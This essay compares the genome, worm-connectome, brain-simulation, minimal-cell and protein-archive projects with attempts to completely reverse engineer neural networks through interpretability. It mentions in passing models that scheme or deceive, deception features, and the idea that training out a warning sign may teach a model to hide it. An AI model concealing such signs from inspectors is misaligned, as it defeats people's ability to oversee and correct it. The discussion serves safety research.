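# Genome, connectome and brain-simulation projects as precedents for completely reverse engineering neural networks

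## The mapping projects and the comparison with neural networks

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies how neural networks, the programs behind chatbots and image recognisers, arrive at their outputs. Developers design a training process instead of writing these programs line by line. The process produces millions or billions of numbers that determine the network's outputs, usually without anyone knowing how. Some researchers hope to decompose such a network completely, dividing it into parts with nothing left over and saying what each part does.

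Biologists have more than fifty years of experience with projects of roughly this kind. They sequenced the human genome, traced the nerve cells of a worm, tried to simulate a human brain, removed a bacterium's nonessential genes, and collected protein structures in a public archive. Interpretability researchers already borrow ideas from biology. The blog post *Neural networks and the human body* calls for a shared atlas of findings about networks, modeled on the human genome. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) trace early attempts to read networks one neuron at a time to the "neuron doctrine" of neuroscience, which treats the single nerve cell as the basic unit of the nervous system.

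The strength of the comparison depends on what each project set out to list and how anyone could tell when the list was complete. A parts list is a catalogue of a system's components, with or without their functions. A completion criterion is a measurable standard, fixed in advance, for deciding when a map is finished. Several of the projects had a parts list but no completion criterion.

### What the biologists mapped

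A genome is the complete set of instructions a body needs, stored in a long DNA molecule with four building blocks, or bases, called A, T, C and G. The human genome has 3.2 billion bases, according to yourgenome's *The Human Genome Project*. The Human Genome Project worked from 1990 to 2003 to determine their order. The resulting sequence alone does not show where a gene begins or what it does. About 70 percent of the original reference sequence came from one donor and the rest from 19 others, according to the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) fact sheet *Human Genome Project*.

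The worm project produced a connectome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a soil worm about a millimetre long. A connectome is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses (the junctions where signals pass) between them. White, Southgate and colleagues (1986), in *The Structure of the Nervous System of the Nematode Caenorhabditis elegans*, cut worms into slices about 50 nanometres thick, photographed them with an electron microscope, and traced each nerve fibre from picture to picture, mostly by hand, across some 8,000 prints. They found 302 neurons in the hermaphrodite, with about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions, which pass current directly from cell to cell. The male has 385 neurons, according to Lab Manager's *First Complete Wiring Diagram of an Animal's Nervous System*, an article on a later diagram from the Emmons laboratory.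 White and colleagues warned that the anatomy would probably not match the working connections exactly, since some chemical signals travel well beyond the point of contact. Measuring how activity in one neuron changes activity in others requires a separate, functional map.

The Human Brain Project began in 2013 with European Union money. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would be able to reconstruct and simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade, as Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* recounts. A whole-brain simulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's activity from its components upward. Building one requires a list of the brain's parts, or a good guess at one, and the finished model has to run. The project grew to 155 institutions in 19 countries, according to the Human Brain Project's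 *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*.

The minimal-cell researchers instead made the system smaller. A minimal cell has a genome that contains little beyond the genes it needs to grow in the laboratory. Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues, in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, started from a synthetic copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that already has few genes. They removed what the cell could lose without dying or growing much more slowly, and in 2016 they reported a living cell, JCVI-syn3.0, with 473 genes. They wanted a cell so simple that they could work out the function of every gene in it. Such a cell is also well suited to whole-cell modeling, which tries to simulate every gene and the main molecular processes. However, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*,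 point out that the list of necessary genes may change with the growth medium.

Proteins are chains that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape strongly affects what it does in the cell. Since 1971, scientists who determine a shape by experiment have deposited the positions of its atoms in an archive called the Protein Data Bank. Deposition was voluntary at first. Berman and Burley, in *Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, describe how structural biologists petitioned to make it a condition of publication, and how most scientific journals came to require it after an international committee issued guidelines in 1989. The archive never had a target number of entries, and it held 250,441 in March 2026, according to wwPDB (2026), the partnership that runs it.

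### What is inside a trained network

A neural network turns its input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. It then usually applies a simple non-linear rule, commonly ReLU, which replaces every negative result with zero. The results are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a neuron. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input.

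The developers of a neural network already have the equivalent of the genome sequence, because every weight is stored exactly in a file. They lack a list of the network's meaningful parts, so someone reading the raw weights is in much the same position as someone reading three billion letters of DNA.

Neurons are the obvious candidates for meaningful parts, and some of them qualify. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites neurons in image networks that respond cleanly to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in large language models, where many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning that each responds to several unrelated things. The other units that engineers build into networks are no better candidates. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads, which carry information from one position in a text to another, are also polysemantic, and that some representations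 appear to spread over several layers.

So researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in a network's activations that they take to represent one concept. Two activations can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and an arrow from the centre to that point has a direction. A thousand activations define a direction in the same way, in a thousand-dimensional space. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives a result close to "queen", as if gender and royalty each had their own direction.

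Exactly what counts as a feature is not fully settled. Elhage and colleagues offer three working definitions and do not commit to any of them. That may be the right approach for ordinary research, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features, because nobody can certify a list as complete without knowing what belongs on it.

The leading account of why neurons are so muddled is superposition: the network stores more features than a layer has neurons, by overlapping their directions. A very small case shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store three concepts, say "dog", "red" and "Tuesday". Give each concept an arrow of length one and set the arrows 120 degrees apart:

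- dog = (1, 0)
- red = (−0.5, 0.87)
- Tuesday = (−0.5, −0.87)

Reading a concept back means multiplying the stored point by that concept's arrow, number by number, adding the two products, and applying ReLU. If the input contains only a dog, the stored point is (1, 0) and the three sums are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negatives into zeros, leaving the correct reading of 1, 0, 0. If the input contains a dog and something red, the point is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings after ReLU are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both concepts register at half strength. If all three concepts are present, the arrows cancel and the point is (0, 0), so all three readings are 0 and none of the concepts register.

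Whether superposition helps depends on how often the concepts appear together. If each of the three appears independently in 5 percent of inputs, two or more coincide in only about 0.7 percent. A layer that stored two concepts cleanly and dropped the third would make errors on the 5 percent of inputs where the third appears. Superposition would lose this advantage if each concept appeared in half of all inputs. It helps when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

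The first neuron takes the value 1 for dog, −0.5 for red and −0.5 for Tuesday, so anyone who studied it in isolation would find that it responds to three unrelated things. The layer represents all three concepts, although neither neuron corresponds to any one of them.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement without anyone designing it. They trained small networks to compress a list of artificial features, x, into fewer dimensions and then recover it, using the formula x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). W contains the arrows, Wᵀ is used to recover the features, and b is an adjustment that helps suppress small errors. Without the ReLU, the network kept only the most important features, one per dimension, but with it the network could represent more features when they were sparse. For three features of equal importance and sparsity in two dimensions, the best arrangement is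 the equilateral triangle above.

They also measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. This is the squared length of the feature's arrow divided by the sum of its squared overlaps with every arrow, including itself. In the triangle this gives 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds. In larger toy networks, the arrows formed opposite pairs (one half per feature), pentagons (two fifths) and tetrahedra (three quarters). They suspected that some of this geometry is specific to the toy networks, and said it was very unclear what carries over to real ones.

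If superposition occurs in real networks, the practical task is to recover the arrows from the activations. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Given enough activations from the two-neuron layer, a successful SAE would recover three arrows. In a real model, nobody knows the right number of arrows beforehand, and the rewritten activations do not quite match the originals. Researchers call the difference the reconstruction error.

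Identifying features is only part of the work, because a list of them does not show how the network gets from one to the next. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one computation. This computation need not be one that a person would choose. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. The network used a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, where a person would add the numbers and carry. Researchers worked this out only afterwards.

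The same paper divides reverse engineering into steps. Researchers break the network into simpler parts, form hypotheses about what each part does and how the parts interact, and test those hypotheses. When a test fails, they revise the hypotheses or the division into parts. The goal of ambitious interpretability is to continue this process until it yields a full, faithful account of the network. Enumerative safety, the proposal to show that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous, needs something close to such an account. In pragmatic interpretability, researchers seek only as much understanding as a stated safety task requires, and they measure progress by results on that task.

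### Recording, predicting, controlling and explaining

"Understanding" a system can mean at least four different things, and claims about brains, genomes and neural networks often switch between these meanings. The tank of a flush toilet is a simple example that shows how they differ.

Recording the parts of a toilet tank means taking it apart and labelling every piece, including the lever, chain, flapper, float, inlet valve and washers. A patient person can complete that list. Someone else could leave the lid on, time a hundred flushes, and predict to within a second or two when the next refill will stop. A third person could control the tank by jiggling the handle when the water won't stop running, as millions of people can without knowing what the handle connects to.

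An explanation describes how a system's parts produce its behaviour, is shorter than the system itself, and predicts what happens when the system is changed. For the tank, one sentence is enough: the float rises with the water and, at a certain height, shuts the valve that lets the water in. This predicts that a punctured float will sink and the water will keep running, even if nobody has ever punctured one. Nobody could have predicted this from the stopwatch records, or from the parts list without first working out what the float was for.

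Sharkey and colleagues combine these achievements in their own definition. They count a network as understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as more precise control. The definition is testable, and it rules out the handle-jiggler, who has no knowledge of mechanism. But the "or" makes the definition easy to meet. A researcher who finds one feature and uses it to steer a model has reached a practical goal through some knowledge of mechanism, but may still be unable to predict much else about the model.

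The biological projects aimed at different items on this list. The genome project, the worm diagram and the Protein Data Bank were mainly recordings. The Human Brain Project sought a simulation that, if it worked, would make predictions and let people try out changes. A simulation as complicated as a brain would not be a shorter description of it, so running one would not by itself explain the brain. The minimal-cell group wanted to know the function of every gene, which is the closest of these goals to explanation, and tried to make this feasible by reducing the number of genes.

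### The projects side by side

| Project | Dates | Cost | Number of parts | Stated goal | Completion criterion | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Genome Project | 1990–2003 | $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | About 3 billion DNA letters | First sequence of the human genome | Fewer than one error per 10,000 letters; gaps only where the technology fails | Declared finished in 2003; another consortium filled the remaining gaps in 2022, NHGRI reports |
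| *C. elegans* wiring diagram | Published 1986 | — | 302 neurons, about 5,000 chemical synapses | Complete reconstruction of a nervous system | No numerical standard; cross-checks | Complete in outline; later diagrams build on it |
| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | €607 million, of €1 billion promised | Tens of billions of neurons | Cell-level simulation of the human brain | None | Closed without the simulation; its EBRAINS platform of tools and data came out of it |
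| Minimal cell (JCVI-syn3.0) | Proposed 1999, reported 2016 | — | 473 genes | A cell in which every gene's function can be determined | Implied by the goal: a function for every gene | About 15% of protein-coding genes still lack a known function, Mushegian and colleagues report |
| Protein Data Bank | 1971 to the present | Archiving costs about 1% of determining the structures | 250,441 entries | Public archive of experimentally determined structures | None; open-ended | Growing; over 20,000 new depositions in 2025 |

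The costs are not directly comparable. NHGRI concedes that exact accounting for the genome project was difficult because it had so many international funders. The €607 million for the Human Brain Project includes contributions from its partners, and Scientific American puts the EU's own share at €406 million. Berman and Burley's 1 percent figure for the Protein Data Bank means that the laboratories that determine the structures bear almost all of the expense. The counts in the parts column are even less comparable, because they use units as different as DNA letters, neurons and genes.

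Only the genome project has an error rate in the criterion column. NHGRI stated it when announcing the project's completion in *International Consortium Completes Human Genome Project* (2003), and a team had already met the standard for chromosome 22 in 1999. The minimal-cell goal can also be checked, by counting the genes that still lack a known function. White and colleagues recorded every synapse twice, once from each of the two cells it joined, and looked again at any that appeared only once. That is a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it sets no threshold for how many a finished map may contain.

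## The case for completing the map first

Some researchers think that the way to understand a complicated system is to list all of its parts before deciding which ones matter. They argue that people who look only for what they expect will miss everything else. A full catalogue takes a lot of work to make, but it reduces the work of every later study. Showing that a system lacks something also requires searching all of it.

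Biologists have long wanted complete descriptions of the systems they study. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* dates the word "genome" to 1920 and "connectome" to 2005. The ending "-ome" came to signal an attempt to capture all the parts of a biological system.

Advocates of connectomes often cite the genome project because it prevailed over its critics. Lichtman and Sanes (2008), in *Ome sweet ome*, point out that people had raised remarkably similar objections to sequencing the genome as to mapping connectomes. *A Student's Guide to Neural Circuit Tracing* lists the objections to the genome project: the full sequence might have little scientific value, the work was exploratory, the technical problems looked insurmountable, and it would cost too much. CUHP's *The Connectome for Beginners*, which argues for a British connectome effort, also cites the genome project as an investment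 that paid off.

The genome project is decent evidence about cost and feasibility, since it improved its own technology as it went along. It is weaker evidence about scientific value. The Human Brain Project was also expensive and technically difficult, and it closed without producing its simulation, so critics are not wrong just because they raise objections similar to those raised against the genome project. Even CUHP concedes that a connectome alone may reveal little about how a circuit works, though it will narrow the possibilities.

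### What selective study misses

In the late nineteenth century, the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal drew the brain's circuits using a stain that coloured individual neurons at random. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) observes that he drew only the connections that fitted the pathway he wanted to illustrate. A modern connectome includes all the connections in a piece of tissue, whether or not they fit a theory. In samples of human cortex, this approach revealed pairs of neurons with much stronger connections than researchers expected. It also revealed knotted axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output), which researchers would probably never have designed a study to find.

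Completeness matters most for studying mechanisms that span many parts. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* describes a map of a whole fruit fly brain, including both sides and the visual regions that an earlier map mostly lacked. Researchers can now trace pathways across the midline, and from the senses to the neurons that carry the brain's output. A gap in the map anywhere along a pathway interrupts the trace. If a map included a random 90 percent of all connections, a pathway ten connections long would have only about a 35 percent chance of appearing whole.

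Neuroscientists usually observe an effect and then test a hypothesis about it. The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* argues that almost every such hypothesis will be wrong, because the brain has hundreds of regions, thousands of cell types and perhaps millions of types of molecule. The essay contrasts this with physics, where engineers can simulate a microchip from the known properties of its components. It proposes doing the same for the worm *C. elegans*. Researchers would map the neurons, synapses and molecules, stimulate each neuron, record how the others respond, and build a simulation from the results. This requires much more than a wiring diagram, which biologists have had for the worm since 1986. Jain and Lichtman admit that a grand synthesis of the worm's genes, wiring and behaviour has been elusive.

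Interpretability researchers can also be misled by what they expect to see. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) gives the example of searching an image network for a dog-head detector. Researchers often do this with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a chosen concept from a layer's activations. The network does contain a dog-head detector, but the layers before it contain detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. Together these predict a dog's head very accurately, so a probe will seem to find a dog-head detector in a layer that may not have one. Olah proposes starting with small features and circuits, where researchers can check claims almost as they would check mathematics, and building up to larger claims from there.

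*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes a similar mistake with a model of a board game. Researchers assumed that the model would represent each square as holding a black or a white piece, but it tracked whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, would not have started from that assumption.

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, compares this to fixing software. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he describes programmers who insert print statements and learn a few bits at a time, building up a picture that may be misleading. When they switch to a debugger, which lets them inspect the running program directly, they discover many wrong assumptions at once. He thinks looking inside a model would help most when its behaviour has several possible explanations, such as when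 it might be scheming.

A broad search can still yield very little. Chen and Flint (2021), in *What connectomics can learn from genomics*, describe an experiment in which researchers manipulated more than two thousand groups of neurons and recorded the behaviour of almost half a million flies. They identified brain regions involved in courtship, aggression and sleep, but no new mechanism. By contrast, researchers who used connectome data to ask how a fly keeps track of its heading found a ring of neurons that works as a compass. Chen and Flint agree that "Brains, like genomes, need to be mapped", but they advise asking questions before the map is finished.

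### Making later studies cheaper

Finding a mutation that causes a disease was once enough to win a scientist a chair at a leading university. Chen and Flint report that, with genomes available, it is now trivial for a single laboratory. The work is easier partly because of databases that anyone can consult, and partly because of the automated sequencing machines that the genome projects helped to develop.

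They doubt that connectomes will have the same effect. A fly researcher with a finished wiring diagram will probably want to compare it with that of a mutant, or of a fly that has been through some experiment, which means making another connectome with very expensive equipment. Connectomes are getting cheaper and faster to make, though. Jain and Lichtman note that the first worm connectome took a decade, while by 2021 researchers had completed eight more in two years, roughly forty times the pace.

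For neural networks, the value of a catalogue depends on how similar the networks are. Copies of a model have identical weights, so a map of one copy works for all of them, but developers keep replacing their models. Olah hopes for universality, meaning that different networks learn the same features and circuits. If this holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and reuse it across models. If it mostly fails, they would have to study a few important models and, in the words of an earlier paper that Olah quotes, "hope they stop changing every year". He reports that many features recur across image models. He also expects features to come in families, such as detectors for the same shape at different angles, which would make a list of millions of features easier to use.

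### Why a network might be easier to finish

Eric Ho runs Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. On Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, host Roelof Botha said Ho's project sounded like the Human Genome Project. Ho agreed, saying "We think about that analogy a lot". He thinks interpretability is easier than neuroscience because neuroscientists struggle to get any signal from a single neuron, while interpretability researchers can read every weight and activation in a network exactly. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* adds that researchers can repeat experiments on a network as often as their computing budget allows.

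When asked whether researchers would ever confidently understand a network's features, circuits and weights, Ho said yes, and that "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out". He added that this might require a new idea of what a network's basic units are. Earlier in the conversation he had called the existing map partial and the technique flawed, and in his written case for Goodfire he is more careful, saying that the timeline is uncertain and success is not guaranteed. He made the prediction in a round of quick questions, and his business depends on the answer. He never defined "it all", so it will be hard to judge in 2028 whether he was right.

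Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, sets a more specific target in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wants something like an MRI scan that could reveal a model's flaws, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He would bet strongly on reaching this within five to ten years, and Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Detecting most problems would be very useful, but it requires much less than a complete account of the model.

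Gao gives no date for full understanding and says it "might not even be possible". Some researchers, including a team at Google DeepMind, had already moved to more pragmatic work when he wrote, but he argues for carrying on because researchers can measure their progress. To check an explanation of a feature, they can use it to predict the feature's activations, replace the real values in the model with the predictions, and see whether performance drops. To check a circuit, they can disable everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives.

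Progress has been made on the second kind of test. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao reports that his team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models to be easy to interpret rather than taking apart existing ones. Every current technique still scores exactly zero on the strongest tests that Gao and his colleagues can think of. He takes this as a sign that the field has plenty of room to improve, but it also means that nobody is close to certifying a finished map.

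### Showing that something is absent

Researchers can show that a model has a feature for deception by finding one, checking that it activates when the model deceives someone, and turning it up or down to see what happens. They do not need to examine the rest of the model. But to show that the model has no such feature, they have to examine everything, because the feature could be in whatever part they skipped. Cajal's stain had the same limitation. It coloured a random subset of neurons, so it could reveal a pathway but could not rule out another one among the cells it left uncoloured.

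Safety researchers would like to make claims of the second kind, such as Olah's examples that a model will never lie or never manipulate its users. Machine learning researchers usually measure average performance on a certain range of inputs, which reveals little about the worst case on untried inputs. They can't test every possible input, but if the model's behaviour depends on a fixed set of features, they could go through those instead. A thousand features that are each either on or off can form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states, a number with 302 digits, but researchers would have only a thousand features to go through. Olah says a complete set would give them "a hook to enumerate over". This is the idea behind enumerative safety, which Elhage and colleagues had proposed as a way to deal with "unknown unknowns". Olah calls it vague and highly speculative.

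Inspecting a list of a model's features for dangerous ones also quickly becomes unreliable when the list has gaps. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If there were exactly a billion, and each was equally likely to be the single dangerous one, a search of 30 million would miss it 97 percent of the time. A list that was 99 percent complete would still leave out 10 million features. The real odds could be worse, because a feature that activates only in rare circumstances gives an SAE few examples to learn from. The labels must also be right, because a dangerous feature with a harmless-sounding label would pass the inspection.

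One commenter on Gao's post argues that answering even a single question about a model with certainty requires knowledge of the whole model, because hidden structure elsewhere could change the answer. The commenter considers this unattainable. Another commenter replies that the alternatives can achieve only so much. If developers find a warning sign inside a model and train the model to remove it, they may teach it to hide the sign instead. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause.

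### Danger from harmless parts

Suppose the list of features is complete and every label is correct. A customer-service model might have one feature that represents a customer's home address and another that makes it answer questions helpfully. The company needs both, and an inspector who reviewed the features one at a time would approve each of them. But together they could lead the model to give a woman's address to her stalker.

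This undermines the advantage of listing features. A list is easier to study than the set of possible states only if people can reason about its entries separately, and here they must also consider combinations. Thirty million features form about 450 trillion pairs. At a million pairs a second, checking them all would take about 14 years, and checking every group of three would take more than 100 million years. Researchers could skip the many features that never activate together and use the network's weights to see which ones influence each other. That would help a lot, but it would require studying circuits, and Amodei expects a model to contain millions of them.

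Superposition adds combinations of features that interact even when their meanings are unrelated, because overlapping features interfere with one another's readings. If a hundred features each overlap with a safety-relevant one by 0.05, changing each of them by 0.1 in the right direction shifts the safety-relevant feature's reading by 0.5, although each change alone shifts it by only 0.005. Elhage and colleagues tested attacks of this kind on their toy networks and found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how much superposition explains similar attacks on real networks.

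Inspectors would also raise many false alarms. *Scaling Monosemanticity* reports features related to betrayal, sycophancy and killer robots, and treats their existence as unsurprising because the model was trained on countless stories about such things. A model without any concept of deception could hardly recognise a scam. A rule against having any dangerous feature would therefore reject almost any capable model. It would be more useful to know when these features activate, which a list of features alone does not show.

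Some of the relevant parts are also outside the network. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers language models that software connects to tools and an external memory. A single pass through the model is a limited computation, but a model that can write notes and read them back can in principle carry out any computation. The paper concludes that nobody can decide or certify the safety of such a system after building it. This worst-case result rules out a single test that works for every possible program, but engineers can still prove that a particular, carefully restricted program is safe. To do that, they need to know how its parts interact over time, which a list of features does not include.

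## The case that a complete map is not an explanation

Some biologists doubt that a complete, error-free catalogue of a system's parts and connections would be enough to understand how the system works. Nobody can test this on a brain, because nobody knows the right answer. Two well-known versions of the argument therefore apply biologists' methods to machines that people designed and already understand.

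### A radio and a microprocessor

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), Yuri Lazebnik recalls a colleague's warning that every busy field of biology reaches a stage where scientists understand less as they learn more facts. Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, and researchers were publishing about 10,000 papers on it a year. He wondered whether the field's methods were to blame, so he imagined using them on a problem with a known solution, fixing a broken transistor radio.

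The radio has about a hundred components. Lazebnik's biologists buy a large supply of identical working radios, open them, and sort the parts by shape and colour. Then they remove parts one at a time. One researcher finds a wire whose removal stops the music. The wire leads to a long extendable rod, which becomes known as the Most Important Component. A rival finds that some radios play well without the rod but need a graphite object instead. The two camps argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs. Anyone who knows radios will guess that the rod and the graphite object are aerials for different wavebands, but the biologists don't.

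Eventually the biologists have listed every component, every connection and the effect of every removal. They can repair a radio if one part has visibly burnt out. But if several adjustable parts are slightly out of tune, they can't find the fault from the parts' appearance or connections. A trained repairman could still fix the radio, and Lazebnik thinks this is because of the language engineers use to describe circuits. A circuit diagram follows fixed rules, records quantities such as the capacitance of each capacitor, and lets an engineer recognise an amplifier in a device he has never seen.

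This is satire, not an experiment, and it mixes two complaints. The biologists never measured how the adjustable parts were set, so a better catalogue would have helped them. They also had no concept of an amplifier, and even a complete catalogue might not have given them one.

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the second complaint separately, on a machine with nothing left to measure. The machine was the MOS 6502, an early processor that, along with a nearly identical version, ran the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari games console. Another team had dissolved the casing in acid, photographed the silicon, and worked out how its 3,510 active transistors (tiny electrical switches) connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording treated the games as three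 behaviours of an animal, although they ran each one for only ten seconds as it started up, with nobody playing.

Electrical engineering students learn how such a chip works, so the correct explanation was already known. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. To add two numbers, for example, it connects two registers, which each store one byte, to an arithmetic unit. That unit contains adders, which are built from logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would recover any of this.

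Neuroscientists often damage a small part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording did the same to every transistor, forcing its input high so that it stayed on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Breaking any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 were necessary for two games, and 186 for only one. A little under half made no difference. The transistors that only one game needed carry out simple steps, such as part of an addition, which that game presumably used before its first picture and the others did not. A transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needed is therefore not specialized for *Donkey Kong*, and testing a fourth game would probably change which transistors seemed specific to one game.

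Another common method is the tuning curve, which plots a neuron's activity against some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording counted each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and plotted its spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors responded strongly to particular levels of brightness. But the five examples they showed had no direct role in setting the brightness, and the pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game. Interpretability researchers run the same risk when they name a feature after the inputs that activate it.

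They analysed the wiring in the part of the chip that holds three registers, using an algorithm for finding cell types in connectomes. The algorithm sorted the transistors into groups that made some sense. One group held stored values in time with the chip's clock. Two others mostly acted as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. Another controlled when the registers could use a shared data line. However, the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and a newcomer couldn't learn from the grouping what a register is for.

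Jonas and Kording applied dimensionality reduction to all the transistors at once. This method looks for a few underlying signals whose mixtures reproduce the activity of many units. They set the number of signals to six by hand because six gave the most interpretable results. Some of the signals rose and fell with the chip's clock, and another tracked whether the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. These are real parts of the design, but the researchers could recognise them only by comparing the six signals with 25 whose purpose they already knew.

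Their other analyses had similar results. Average activity in patches of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but the rhythms were by-products of the computation. Pairs of transistors looked almost independent, yet a model that assumed independence failed badly on larger groups. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in one game it missed the influence in the other direction.

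The methods found plenty of structure, but they related the transistors to games and pixels, the things the experimenters could observe. The chip is designed around instructions and arithmetic, which all three games use. Its small parts are also nested inside larger ones, and none of the methods searched for nesting. The complete map was still valuable, since nobody could have built the simulation without it.

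### Levels of description

The vision scientist David Marr gave the classic account of what such methods leave out. He and Tomaso Poggio described information-processing systems at three levels. The computational level is what problem the system solves, and why. The algorithmic level is the steps and representations it uses. The implementation level is the physical parts that carry out the steps.

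Working out what time it will be five hours after ten o'clock is a problem of addition on a clock face. A child might count round the dial, while the small network that learned modular addition used waves, so the problem has at least two algorithms. Either could run on a laptop or on paper, so each algorithm also has more than one implementation.

Marr (1982), in *Vision*, points out that nobody can understand flight by studying only feathers, because aerodynamics explains what the feathers are for. He also says that nobody can understand the fast Fourier transform by studying the transistors of the IBM computer that runs it. Those transistors could also run a payroll program, and a different computer could run the transform.

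Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, ask whether examining the processors is the best way to infer the processes behind behaviour. Many neuroscientists manipulate neurons to find out which are necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. Krakauer and colleagues consider it equally important to break the behaviour into parts, through theory and careful experiments. In Jonas and Kording's experiments, for example, starting up *Donkey Kong* used many of the chip's functions at once, so the effect of a broken transistor was hard to interpret. They think their damage experiments would have been more meaningful if the chip had been repeating a single mathematical operation.

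Starting from behaviour has limits too. Nobody who saw only the answers of the clock-arithmetic network would have guessed that it used waves.

Alex Gomez-Marin, who co-wrote the Krakauer paper, applies the argument to large mapping projects in *Promisomics and the Short-Circuiting of Mind* (2021). He accuses their advocates of drawing "vertical" conclusions, about how levels relate, from "horizontal" results, which map a single level. Advocates of a mouse connectome had compared the worm's connectome to the width of an airplane seat and the mouse's to the distance from Boston to Lisbon. Gomez-Marin replies that someone could photograph every inch of that route without learning whether the traveller was going to a wedding or a funeral. He also objects to collecting every detail merely because nobody knows which details matter. Hormones, muscles, gut microbes and the environment all influence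 the brain, so the same reasoning would require complete maps of those too.

Much of Gomez-Marin's case concerns missing data. He notes that a wiring diagram omits the signals and the chemicals that change how easily neurons fire. Mappers could respond by recording more. The argument about levels is a more serious problem for them because it applies even to a complete map. The chip is better evidence for that argument than any animal. Gomez-Marin accepts that connectomes help researchers design experiments and understand simple movements, but he does not think they will explain minds.

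### Compressing a trained network

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define an artificial network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, which are far harder to understand than the code. Similarly, the brain's rules for development and learning may be much simpler than the connections they produce. One might therefore argue that anyone who knows a network's wiring, weights and training recipe already understands it.

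The recipe does have some qualities of an explanation. It is short, and it predicts the effects of some changes. For example, a network trained without any pictures of cats will probably be bad at recognising them. But the 100 lines produce the weights only when combined with the training pictures, which may take up more space than the network does. We also can't tell from the recipe whether the network recognises a cat by its ears or by the furniture around it. The developers of a deceptive model could know its training code perfectly without knowing that the model was deceptive.

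*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers artificial networks whose wiring, activity, learning rule and entire training history are all known, and asks what it would mean to understand them. It also asks whether researchers could reach that understanding with far fewer measurements. In one example, the connections in a simulated network of 5,000 neurons are so regular that six numbers are enough to describe the activity of every neuron at any moment. This network was linear and much simpler than a language model.

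In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that large models will not compress nearly so well. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, but people need an explanation short enough to grasp, ideally one that fits in short-term memory. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could shrink the model's behaviour by a factor of at least a billion, to less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. If this were possible, they say, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

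One paragraph is too strict a limit for an explanation, since nobody could explain the 6502 microprocessor in one. Engineers explain a one-bit adder once, then reuse the explanation for every bit position in a sum. They look at the details of whichever part they need and ignore the rest.

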